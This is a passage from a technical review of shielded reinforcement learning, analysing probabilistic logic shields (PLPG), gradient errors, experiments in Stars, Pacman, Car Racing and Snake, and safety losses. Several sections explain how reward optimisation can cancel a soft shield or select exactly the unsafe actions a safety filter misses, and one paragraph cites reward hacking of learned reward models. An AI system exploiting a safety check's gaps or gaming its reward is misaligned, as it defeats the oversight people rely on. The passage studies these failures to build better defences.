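The first term on the right is the correct gradient and the second is an error. Suppose that every action brings the same return, c. Training should then leave the policy unchanged, and the first term is indeed zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The error term is c∇log P_π(safe|s), which makes the base policy safer by accident if c is positive and pushes it towards unsafe actions if c is negative.

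With c = −1, the update in the example raises the risky action's score at a rate of 0.27. Each −1 makes the action just taken less likely, and under the shield the agent takes the cautious action 77% of the time, so most of these reductions fall on the cautious action. Negative returns are common early in training. In all three of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every action carries a penalty of 0.1, so nearly all returns are negative until the agent finds a reward.

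Many algorithms reduce this error without being designed to. They subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return from that state, from the return, so that Ψ measures how much better than usual the action was. If the baseline exactly matches the shielded policy's average return, the mean of Ψ is zero and the error disappears. A learned baseline is never exact, and is usually least accurate early in training. With rejection sampling, another fix is to count each rejected draw as an action and give it the same Ψ as the action that finally passed. The extra gradient terms cancel the error on average.

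Huang and Ontañón measured the effect of the mismatch in a simple strategy game, where an agent had to harvest resources and a mask removed choices that the rules did not allow. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each batch of experience changes the policy. On the smallest map, agents solved the task after 9% of the training steps with the correct gradient and 12% with the mismatched one. On the largest map, which had far more forbidden choices, they needed 18% with the correct gradient and 49% with the mismatched one. The mismatch mostly slowed learning and did little harm to the final reward. Agents trained with the mismatched gradient ended at 38.5 on the largest map, compared with 40 for the correct gradient, and at about 60 on the smallest, again compared with 40. In the full game, which is much harder,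 *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports that the correct gradient was clearly superior.

Yang and colleagues also object that the mismatch can leave some actions untried. Off-policy algorithms, which learn about one policy from the actions of another, need the acting policy to try every action that the learned policy might take. A hard shield breaks this condition when the base policy gives some probability to a forbidden action, because the agent never takes that action. The usual correction weights each experience by π/π+, which would mean dividing by zero for the forbidden action. For a soft shield, the weight is P_π(safe|s) / P(safe|s,a), or about 2.2 for the risky action in the example. If the predicate put that action's safety at 0.001, the weight would be about 500, and a few experiences would dominate the estimate.

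This is a problem only if the designer wants to know how the base policy would perform without its shield. If the aim is a good shielded policy, the policy that acts is also the one that learns, so no correction is needed.

### Whether the gradient leads to an optimum

Yang and colleagues claim that PLPG converges to an optimal policy given perfect safety information in all states. They argue that the safety loss then vanishes, leaving the shielded policy gradient, and that the policy gradient theorem guarantees convergence.

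The first half of the claim is right, provided each state has at least one safe action. With perfect information, every P(safe|s,a) is 0 or 1, so the shielded policy takes only safe actions. Its safety is then 1, and the loss, −log 1, is zero. PLPG therefore becomes ordinary masking with the correct gradient, which Huang and Ontañón had already shown to be sound.

The second half is overstated. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2000, gives a formula for the gradient of the expected return. With suitable step sizes, following that gradient can bring the policy to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may be only a local optimum. The same network weights serve many states, so training can stop where every small change to the weights does more harm in some states than good in others, even though a large change would help overall.

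Theorists have proved stronger results for policies that store a separate score for each state and action. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), this work assumes that all actions are admissible. The results probably carry over to a fixed mask, because deleting the forbidden actions leaves a smaller problem in which every action is admissible. They do not cover the neural networks that PLPG trains. For those networks, we can say only that the shielded gradient points in the right direction, while the mismatched one may not.

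### Training with the shield on

A designer could avoid all this by training without a shield and adding one afterwards, but that gives up safety during training, and some evidence suggests it also produces worse policies. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression* explains how this can happen. When an unshielded agent learns to avoid an action in visited states where it is invalid, the network's shared features also make that action exponentially less likely in unvisited states where it is valid.

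*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compared ways of applying the same hard rules. In a maze with locked doors and hidden keys, agents without rules succeeded 88.8% of the time. Adding the rules only after training gave 90.0%, and applying them throughout gave 98.2%. Teaching the rules to the network and then removing them gave 93.8%, but those agents could break the rules again. However, the rules also triggered useful actions automatically, such as picking up a key within reach, so the agents had more help than an ordinary shield would give. The rules also concerned what the agent was able to do, and no danger was involved.

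An agent trained behind a shield usually needs to keep it. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average reward on the largest map fell from 40 to 17, and the agent made about 150 invalid choices in an episode of at most 200 steps. This happens because the masked gradient is zero for forbidden actions, so training doesn't push the network to lower their scores. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that PLPG trains the base policy to work well with the shield, so without the shield it may be neither safe nor rewarding.

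### PLPG against PPO and a rejection shield

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three simulated environments with two configurations each. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid while avoiding fires. In one configuration its moves always succeed, and in the other each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Pacman is similar but has one or two moving fires, depending on the configuration. In Car Racing, the agent drives around a smoother or curlier track and has to stay off the grass. Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every run with five random seeds.

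The experiments compared PLPG with PPO, which had no safety information, and with VSRL, a rejection shield that Hunt and colleagues introduced in 2021. A variant, ε-VSRL, accepts any action with small probability ε. All the agents except PPO had the same safety sensors, which were either perfect or noisy with over 99% accuracy. The table gives total violations during training, scaled to between 0 and 1 in each configuration.

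| Configuration | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, slips | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one fire | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two fires | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
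| Car Racing, smoother | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Yang and colleagues report that, with noisy sensors, PLPG's violations were 51.3% lower than PPO's and 24.5% lower than VSRL's, while its return was 4.5% higher than PPO's and 6.5% higher than VSRL's. These figures seem to be percentage-point differences between averages on a 0-to-1 scale. Read that way, the return figures match the published averages exactly, but the violation figures match only roughly. In relative terms, PLPG's average violations in the table are about 58% lower than PPO's and 41% lower than VSRL's. Similarly, the finding that VSRL had 18% more violations than PPO in Car Racing with perfect sensors is a percentage-point difference (0.755 versus 0.575), and the relative increase is 31%.

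Yang and colleagues chose the safety coefficient α separately for each configuration, picking whichever of five values led to the fewest violations, so PLPG had a tuning advantage over PPO and plain VSRL in this comparison. Averaging the scaled results across tasks also hides large differences between them. Car Racing accounts for nearly three quarters of PLPG's lead over VSRL with noisy sensors. In Stars with reliable moves, where the rules capture the danger completely, the rejection shield had almost no violations, so PLPG had little to improve on.

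Yang and colleagues attribute the Car Racing result to inertia, which the sensors miss. They argue that such an agent must be able to act slightly unsafely in order to learn, which PLPG allows but VSRL doesn't. This explanation doesn't fit the case of perfect sensors, where every action gets a safety estimate of exactly 0 or 1 because the car-racing rules contain no probabilities of their own. The soft shield then forbids the same actions as the rejection shield, and the safety loss is zero. According to the published equations, PLPG and VSRL then differ only in whether they differentiate log π+ or log π.

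If the code follows the equations, most of the gap between 0.84 and 0.21 on the smoother track must come from the gradient mismatch. That would be a much larger effect than Huang and Ontañón found, and other implementation differences could explain the gap.

### What rounding does to a sensor reading

VSRL needs yes-or-no inputs, so Yang and colleagues rounded each noisy reading to 0 or 1. In their example from Stars, the sensors give a 0.6 chance of fire above the agent, 0.4 to the right, and 0.1 each below and to the left. After rounding, fire is certain above and ruled out everywhere else. Moving right then appears as safe as moving left, even though fire is four times as likely on the right.

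The damage depends on the base policy's action probabilities. Suppose it moves right with probability 0.6 and gives each of the other four actions, including staying put, a probability of 0.1. The hard shield blocks the upward move and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of moving right to 0.67. The soft shield lowers the probability of moving right to 0.53. Policy safety, measured with the original readings, is 0.71 with the hard shield and 0.73 with the soft one. If the base policy instead gives all five actions equal probability, the hard shield yields the higher safety, 0.85 compared with 0.83, because it removes the worst action completely.

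Rounding does more harm when a rule combines several readings. Suppose an action is unsafe if either of two independent hazards is present, and each has a 0.4 chance. The action is then unsafe with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, but rounding the readings first turns both into 0, so the shield treats the action as safe. A designer who needs a yes-or-no verdict can avoid this by combining the probabilities first and rounding only the result. The cut-off also doesn't have to be 0.5. A shield that rejected any action with more than a 0.3 chance of fire would have blocked the move to the right.

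Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding harmed safety in their experiments, but their results offer little support for this. VSRL averaged 0.58 violations with perfect sensors and 0.55 with noisy sensors whose readings were rounded. Harmful rounding should also have widened the gap between VSRL and PLPG, but the gap was about the same in both cases. The sensors may have been too accurate to produce enough uncertain readings for rounding to matter. An experiment with much worse sensors would be a fairer test of the main argument for soft shields.

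### Q-learning and several agents

Some algorithms have no policy gradient to correct. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and derives its policy from these estimates. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a soft shield on the derived policy and add the safety loss to the usual training objective:

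$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V' - Q(s,a)\big)^2 - \alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)\Big]$$

V′ is the estimated value of the next state. In Q-learning it is the highest Q(s′,a′) over all next actions a′, and in SARSA it is Q(s′,a′) for the action the agent takes next.

They prove that this converges to the best safe policy under perfect safety information, if the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair, tries every safe pair infinitely often and shrinks its step sizes suitably. They leave open whether it converges with neural networks.

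Chatterji and Acar state an objective that takes the maximum in V′ over all actions, but the proof takes it over safe actions only, which they call a minor change of notation. The difference can matter a great deal because the shield prevents the agent from trying unsafe actions, so the values of those actions are never updated. If all values start at 0 and every real return is negative, a forbidden action will look best in every state, and the agent will overestimate the value of reaching that state. An implementation should therefore apply the mask inside the maximum as well. SARSA avoids the problem because it uses only actions that have passed through the shield.

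Chatterji and Acar also use shields with multiple agents, giving each agent its own. They state that the agents' joint policy is then at least as safe as without shields, and strictly safer whenever any agent's base policy violates its shield. The first claim follows from the single-agent proof, but the second is false in general because a soft shield changes nothing when all of an agent's actions are equally unsafe. The guarantee also defines each agent's safety by that agent's own predicate, so two robots could both move into the same empty square if neither robot's predicate depends on the other's next move.

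The experiments use "safe" to mean following a norm, such as cooperating. In Stag-Hunt, each of two players chooses between a large reward, which they get only if both choose it, and a small reward that either can get alone. Unshielded agents settled on the small reward and earned 2 per round, while agents whose shield forbade that choice earned 5. Because the shield forced the agents to cooperate, the result confirms only that the shielding mechanism works.

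A grid version of the game is more informative. Two unshielded agents caught an average of 0.1 stags per episode. A weak shield, whose rule called for cooperation only when both were near a stag, raised this to 13, and a stronger shield raised it to 77. The average safety scores were 0.96 with the weak shield and 0.95 with the stronger one. These scores are not comparable because they measure compliance with different rules, and neither measures how well the agents hunted.

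When agents shared one network, shielding some of them also changed how the others behaved. In a five-player investment game, cooperation rose with the number of shielded agents, and sharing the network strengthened the effect. This was true even when cooperation was a losing strategy, in which case the average reward fell.

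## Why a shielded policy can still learn unsafe behaviour

A soft shield makes unsafe actions less likely but rarely rules them out. Yang and colleagues warn that when the safety definition is uncertain, the agent may still take unsafe actions, and the shielded policy gradient may then encourage policies that are "unsafe but rewarding". They don't derive this result, but it follows in a few lines from the definition of the shield.

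### How training cancels a soft shield

Since a soft shield in effect adds log P(safe|s,a) to each action's score, in a state with one cautious and one risky action

$$\log\frac{\pi^+(\text{risky})}{\pi^+(\text{cautious})} = \log\frac{\pi(\text{risky})}{\pi(\text{cautious})} + \log\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{risky})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{cautious})}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the risky action under the shield, and the last term is the shield's entire effect. That term is constant while the predicate is fixed, and in the one-state example it is log 0.3, or −1.20. The network controls the other term on the right, and training can raise it by 1.20 or more.

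| Risky action, base policy | Risky action, shielded policy | Expected reward with shield | Policy safety, base | Policy safety, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 7.6 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In every row, the shielded policy is safer than its base policy, as Yang and colleagues' proof guarantees. But the proof does not compare the trained policy with one trained without a shield. As the base policy shifts towards the risky action, the safety gained from the shield falls from 0.19 to less than 0.02.

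This shift comes from the gradient of the expected reward. With the cautious action's score fixed at 0, the gradient with respect to the risky action's score is π+(risky) × π+(cautious) × (10 − 1). It starts at 1.60, compared with 2.25 without a shield, and stays positive however unsafe the risky action is, because the predicate affects the gradient only through the action probabilities. If the network stores a separate score for each action, shielded training follows exactly the same path as unshielded training that starts with the risky score 1.20 lower. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the shielded probability of the risky action rises from 0.23 to 0.49 in six steps.

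### Why only exact zeros forbid anything

The same cancellation works for any number of states and actions. Let μ be any policy that gives every action some probability, however small. If every P(safe|s,a) is above zero, the network can produce the base policy

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu(a\mid s)\,/\,P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(b\mid s)\,/\,P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)}$$

The shield multiplies each of these probabilities by P(safe|s,a), which undoes the division, and renormalising gives π+ = μ. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore produce any such policy through the shield. Neither a shielded network nor an ordinary softmax network can take one action with certainty, but both can get arbitrarily close. If rewards are bounded and discounted, the best attainable return is therefore the same with or without the shield. Training then still optimises towards the most rewarding policy,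 even if that policy is unsafe.

Exact zeros are different because no finite score can outweigh them, but neural sensors seldom produce them. Yang and colleagues' noisy sensors end in a sigmoid, whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so their soft shield never completely forbids an action. This may be why, in Stars with reliable moves, training with the shielded gradient alone led to scaled violations of 0.29 with noisy sensors and 0.00 with perfect ones. Programmers can also remove zeros by accident when they clip probabilities to a small positive number to keep the logarithms finite, which turns a prohibition into a penalty that training can overcome.

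How much harm this does depends on the reward. If the most rewarding policy is also safe, cancelling the shield does no harm in the long run. In Stars, hitting a fire ends the episode, so an agent that is good at collecting stars has a reason to avoid fires. But every move reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that hasn't learned to find stars loses 20 over a full episode of 200 steps and only 0.1 if it walks into a neighbouring fire. In Car Racing, driving on the grass carries no penalty, so a car that cuts a corner misses at most some of the small rewards for following the track.

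### What limits the cancellation in practice

Training may end before the network has learned to cancel the shield's effect. If the risky action's safety estimate were 0.001 instead of 0.3, its shielded probability would start at about 0.001 and the gradient would be tiny. Reaching an even split would take about 1,100 of the exact gradient steps described above, whereas an estimate of 0.3 requires between six and seven. A real agent estimates the gradient from experience, and at first it would try the action only about once in every thousand visits to the state. A very low estimate can therefore almost prohibit the action in a short run, while a moderately risky action may quickly become likely again. Longer training can also make the policy less safe for this reason.

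Many policy gradient algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy's choices spread out, which discourages very lopsided policies. If the bonus applies to the shielded policy with weight β, the best probability of taking the risky action in the example is

$$\pi^+(\text{risky}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-9/\beta}}$$

This is 0.86 for β = 5 and 0.9999 for β = 1. P(safe|s,a) doesn't appear in the formula, so the bonus keeps the policy closer to an even split without favouring the safer action.

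The effect of sharing parameters across states is harder to predict. To cancel the shield completely, the network has to raise each score by an amount that matches the predicate's estimate in that state. If the estimate is 0.3 for one image and 0.9 for another that the network cannot tell apart, it can offset only some average of the two, and the shield keeps part of its effect. However, sharing can also do harm, because a preference for accelerating learned on clear roads may carry over to roads with obstacles.

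### When reward selects for the predicate's misses

A hard shield blocks every unsafe action that its predicate recognises, and the network cannot override it. The agent can still learn unsafe actions that the predicate misses. Suppose that an agent can choose among 100 shortcuts, all unsafe and all more rewarding than the safe route, and that a predicate with 99% sensitivity checks each one, with independent errors. The probability that at least one shortcut gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one does, an agent that optimises reward will learn to take it every time, so the predicate will miss every shortcut the trained agent uses, despite its 99% sensitivity.

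Blocking the other shortcuts even helps the agent find the one that passed, because the agent no longer spends trials on the blocked ones. Testing the predicate on randomly chosen actions would not reveal this problem, since the 99% figure is correct for those actions.

The gaps in the Car Racing rules are misses of this kind. They explain how a car with a hard shield could leave the track, but not why it did so more often than an unshielded car, which could make the same mistakes.

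In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) start with a perfect filter, which misses no unsafe action and intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. They prove that a policy that is optimal behind this filter is safe when run through the same filter, and earns as much return as the best safe policy.

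They then trained a simulated car to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and to circle at speed inside a walled square. One filter relied on a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. With the simulation check, there were no violations in either task across five training runs. With the learned estimate, there were violations in both tasks, although fewer than with either of two unfiltered baselines. The comparison shows that errors in a learned estimate can lead to violations, but Oh and colleagues did not test whether the policy had learned to favour actions wrongly classified as safe. The simulation check needs an accurate simulator, which many designers don't have.

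Research on learned reward models provides more direct evidence of selection. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grows as optimisation gets stronger, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which a substitute reward, given for surface features, kept rising during training while the true reward stayed flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes such gaps to optimisation moving the policy into regions with few labels, where the learned reward may extrapolate wrongly.

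The gap need not widen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overstates every reward by the same amount and so still ranks all the options correctly. Whether the gap widens depends on whether the errors coincide with the behaviour that optimisation favours. In safe reinforcement learning they often will, because the fast line through a corner tends to earn high reward and to be where a crude rule underestimates the danger.

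### Policies that need their shield

Huang and Ontañón's agents performed badly once their mask was removed. This dependence matters if a designer hopes to remove the shield after training because it is too slow or too cautious.

Other shields create the same dependence in different ways. With a replacement shield, proposing an unsafe action earns the same reward as proposing the backup action directly, so the reward doesn't train the network to prefer the safe one. With a soft shield, the base policy cancels the shield's effect by choosing risky actions more often than the shielded policy does. In the one-state example, the base policy has to choose the risky action 77% of the time for the shielded policy to choose it half the time, so the agent would take it 77% of the time if the shield were removed.

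Algorithms that learn action values have a similar problem, because they get no data on blocked actions. Training the value estimates on the action the filter executed, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises, does not provide this data.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the shield is removed. The experiment used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour. A snake can also lose by crashing. At each crossing, the shield calculated the lowest achievable probability of a collision over a fixed number of steps for each available corridor, and blocked the corridors where it was above a threshold. If every corridor was above the threshold, the shield allowed the safest one.

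Könighofer and colleagues trained the agents with deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps under four conditions: without a shield, with a strict shield that blocked any action with a collision risk above 0.01, and with two "informed" shields that also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. One informed shield used the same strict threshold, and the other used a permissive threshold of 0.5. The penalty was meant to teach the agent about dangers it never experienced.

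The comparison covered a conservative agent and a reckless one. The conservative agent received 30 for each apple, 100 for winning by eating apples and −100 for a loss or tie. The reckless agent received 10 for each apple and 100 for any win, including a win by cutting off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. It received −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. In both cases, all the shielded variants earned more reward during training than the unshielded agent.

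Every 10,000 steps, Könighofer and colleagues interrupted training and played 1,000 games without the shield. In these games, the order seen during training largely reversed, and agents trained without a shield generally had fewer collisions than those trained with one. For the reckless agent, they also tested each final policy in 1,000 games, with and without a strict shield.

| Training of the reckless agent | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
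|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, −100 per blocked action | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies won about equally often, and the small differences could easily be chance. With the shield off, the agent trained without one won 43 fewer games, and the agent trained behind the plain strict shield won 208 fewer. The penalty reduced the drop to 143 wins for the strict threshold and 184 for the permissive one. Wins are an indirect measure of safety, because the other snake can also win by finishing its apples first. However, the shield prevented all collisions in these tests, so the drop gives a rough idea of how many games each agent lost through collisions.

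The penalty worked better with the conservative agent, where the strict informed shield significantly reduced collisions. The permissive informed shield did not, nor did the strict shield without a penalty. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may confuse the agent because it punishes actions that could lead to a collision later, instead of the action that directly causes one. Another possible reason is that the shielded agent is penalised for a dangerous turn but never experiences what follows, so it has no practice at recovering when it makes that turn with the shield off.

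These results show that punishing blocked actions is not a reliable substitute for keeping the shield. They come from one game and a single final policy for each variant, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Removing the shield while the agent is still learning

The snakes had no chance to adapt after losing the shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) gave their agents that chance in six grid tasks where the agent could see only part of its situation. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. Some lost the shield abruptly after the first 1,000 episodes. For others, the shield acted with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

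After learning, agents that had never had a shield averaged 1,023 violations per task, compared with 502 for agents whose shield was removed suddenly, 5 for those whose shield was removed gradually, and none for those that kept it. During learning, the counts for these four groups were 3,153, 1,867, 27 and 0. The 27 is partly due to how slowly the shield was removed, since a shield that still acts most of the time prevents most accidents. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence that the gradual-removal agents had learned to avoid the danger themselves.

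Gradually removing the shield works only if unsafe actions lower the agent's reward. Several of these tasks gave a reward of −10 or −1,000 for a forbidden outcome, so the agents had an incentive to change their behaviour as the shield faded. In a task like Car Racing, where driving on the grass is not penalised, fading out the shield would return the agent to ordinary reward maximisation. The agent also has to make some real mistakes, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical machine.

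A safety reward can also help the policy learn while the filter is still on. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter based on a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter changed each proposed action only as much as needed to stop this value from falling too fast. A separate reward depended on the action the policy had proposed, so an unsafe proposal could lower the reward even when the filter corrected it. The physical robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

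This result is more encouraging than the snake experiments, but the tasks, algorithms and penalties all differ, so it is hard to say why the approach worked better here. Successful robot trials also do not guarantee safety in situations that the training did not cover.

A policy's dependence on its safety filter does no harm if the filter stays on, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats the dependence as useful, because a policy that trains behind a filter can learn to "cooperate" with it and choose strategies that trigger fewer overrides. This requires using the same filter in training and deployment. A more permissive filter installed later may let through unsafe actions that the old one had always blocked, even if the new filter is more accurate on average.

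## Adding a loss that penalises unsafe policies

Training can cancel a soft shield's effect even while the shield is on, because training optimises only the reward. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second objective, a loss that is high when the shielded policy is unsafe. The loss changes what the network learns without blocking any action, and the shield makes unsafe actions less likely in the meantime.

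### The safety loss

The safety loss in a state is minus the logarithm of the shielded policy's safety:

$$L(s) = -\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s) = -\log \sum_a P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi^+(a\mid s)$$

The loss is zero if the policy is completely safe according to the predicate, and it grows without limit as policy safety approaches zero. In the one-state example, the loss is 0.18 at the start of training, when the shielded policy takes the risky action with probability 0.23. It rises to 1.13 when that probability reaches 0.97.

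Yang and colleagues take this form from the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018 to train networks whose outputs should obey a logical rule. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the outputs obey the rule. Suppose the rule is that an image shows either a cat or a dog but not both, and a classifier gives the image a 0.6 chance of showing a cat and, independently, a 0.5 chance of showing a dog. The rule holds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Training can reduce this loss without a label for the image.

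Training can reduce the safety loss without any accidents. The predicate rates every action in a state, so the loss can make an action less likely before the agent has tried it, whereas a reward signal works only afterwards. However, the loss depends entirely on the predicate, so an action that the predicate wrongly rates as safe adds nothing to the loss.

The losses over an episode add up to minus the log of the product of the policy's safety in each state visited. If the risks at different steps are independent, that product is the predicate's estimate of the chance of avoiding a violation in those states. Even a loss of 0.01 per step adds up to 2 over 200 steps, which corresponds to a 14% chance of avoiding a violation.

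Under a correct hard shield, the loss is zero because every allowed action has a safety of 1. The loss is also zero when a hard predicate is confident but wrong, so a loss of zero is not evidence that the agent is safe. If the shield allows no action, the formula for π+ divides by zero, and a program that falls back on an arbitrary action gets an infinite loss.

The gradient of the loss has a simple form. Let π++ be the policy that results from applying the soft shield a second time, to π+. Differentiating the logarithm gives

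$$\nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s) = \sum_a \frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi^+(a\mid s)}{P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^+(a\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{++}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+(a\mid s)\big]$$

For a softmax network, the gradient with respect to an action's score is π++(a|s) − π+(a|s), the change in probability that a second pass of the shield would cause. In the example, a second pass would reduce the risky action's probability from 0.23 to 0.08, so the gradient is −0.15. If every action in a state is equally unsafe, a second pass would not change the probabilities, so the gradient is zero however large the loss is.

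### The combined update

PLPG adds this gradient to the shielded policy gradient, weighted by the safety coefficient α:

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^+(a_t\mid s_t) + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s_t)\Big]$$

One round of training goes as follows:

1. In each state, the network outputs the base policy π and the predicate outputs P(safe|s,a) for every action.
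2. The program multiplies the two, renormalises to get π+, and draws the agent's action from π+.
3. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the predicate's outputs.
4. After collecting a batch, it estimates Ψ for each step from the rewards.
5. It recomputes π+ with the current weights and calculates log π+ for the action taken and log P_π+(safe|s) for the whole policy. It treats the predicate's outputs as constants, so that the loss cannot fall by altering the sensors.
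6. It moves the weights a small step in the direction g.

In the example, the reward part of g raises the risky action's score at a rate of 1.60, and the safety part lowers it at a rate of 0.15α. With α = 1, the score still rises at a rate of 1.45. When the risky action's probability reaches 0.97, the rates are 0.28 and 0.07, so the safety part has grown from 9% to 24% of the reward part. It grows because the logarithm makes a given drop in safety increase the loss more when safety is already low. The value of α determines whether the loss stops the drift towards the risky action or only slows it.

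The sign in front of α is easy to get wrong, and equation 7 in the preprint by Yang and colleagues has a minus where it needs a plus. Reinforcement learning moves the weights up the gradient of the return, so using the printed expression would make the policy less safe. In the example, it would raise the risky action's score at a rate of 1.60 + 0.15α. The mistake probably comes from mixing gradient ascent on the return with gradient descent on the loss, since −∇log P_π+(safe|s) is the correct gradient of the loss but has to be subtracted in an ascent step.

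The published version (Yang and colleagues) describes the goal as maximising a linear combination of policy safety and expected return, which requires a plus sign before α log P_π+(safe|s). Chatterji and Acar minimise an objective containing −α log P_π+(safe|s), which has the same effect. The experiments probably used the right sign too, because adding the loss reduced violations in several tasks. Most deep learning libraries minimise by default, so the programmer would minimise −Ψ log π+ − α log P_π+(safe|s).

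Yang and colleagues trained with PPO and reused each batch 15 times. PPO stops the reward term from pushing an action's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, 10% in their settings. If the program does not apply this limit to the safety loss, as is usual for extra terms, the loss can keep changing the policy after the reward term has stopped, and may then have more influence than one would expect from α.

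### The effect of earlier actions

The combined update accounts for how the policy behaves in the states it visits, but not for how it came to visit them. To see what is missing, take the expected sum of the losses over an episode:

$$J_L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} L_\theta(s_t)\Big]$$

The weights affect this in two ways. They determine the loss in each state, and they determine how likely each sequence of states is. The probability of a sequence is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the weights. The gradient of its logarithm is therefore the sum of ∇log π+(a_t|s_t) over the steps. Applying the product rule gives

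$$\nabla_\theta J_L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta L_\theta(s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi^+(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k>t} L_\theta(s_k)\Big]$$

The inner sum includes only later states because an action cannot affect the states that came before it, and those terms average to zero.

The first term, the direct term, makes the policy safer in the states it already visits. The second, the credit term, makes actions less likely if they lead to states with a high loss. PLPG keeps only the direct term.

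Suppose an agent at a fork can enter a narrow corridor or take a detour. Both moves have a safety of 1, and the detour stays safe. In the corridor, every action has a safety of 0.3, but the corridor gives 1 more in reward. The direct term is zero both at the fork and in the corridor, because the actions available in each place all have the same safety. PLPG will therefore learn to take the corridor whatever the value of α. The soft shield won't prevent this, since it responds only to differences in safety between actions. The credit term adds a penalty of 1.20α for taking the corridor, so the agent learns to take the detour once α exceeds about 0.83.

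To add the credit term, the program subtracts αL(s_{t+1}) from the reward at step t before estimating Ψ, treats the subtracted amount as a constant, and keeps the direct term as before. This can favour an accident over a long episode, because the loss is never negative and an accident that ends the episode stops the loss from accumulating. If the loss averages 0.05 per step, surviving 200 steps adds up to a loss of 10, while deliberately stepping into a fire that the predicate gives a 0.01 chance of being safe adds only 4.6. A designer who adds the credit term to a task like this should also penalise the accident itself. A predicate that looks further ahead is an alternative to the credit term, since it could recognise the danger at the fork.

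### Penalties in the reward

A designer can instead subtract a penalty from the reward. Since Ψ estimates the return, the penalty also counts against the earlier actions that led to it. The penalty could depend on several things.

| Signal | What it depends on | Needs accidents | Counts against earlier actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety loss, as in PLPG | The predicate's rating of the whole policy | No | No |
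| Cost per violation | Actual breaches | Yes | Yes |
| Cost per intervention | Proposals that the shield blocks | No | Yes |
| Cost of correction | Distance between the proposed and executed actions | No | Yes |

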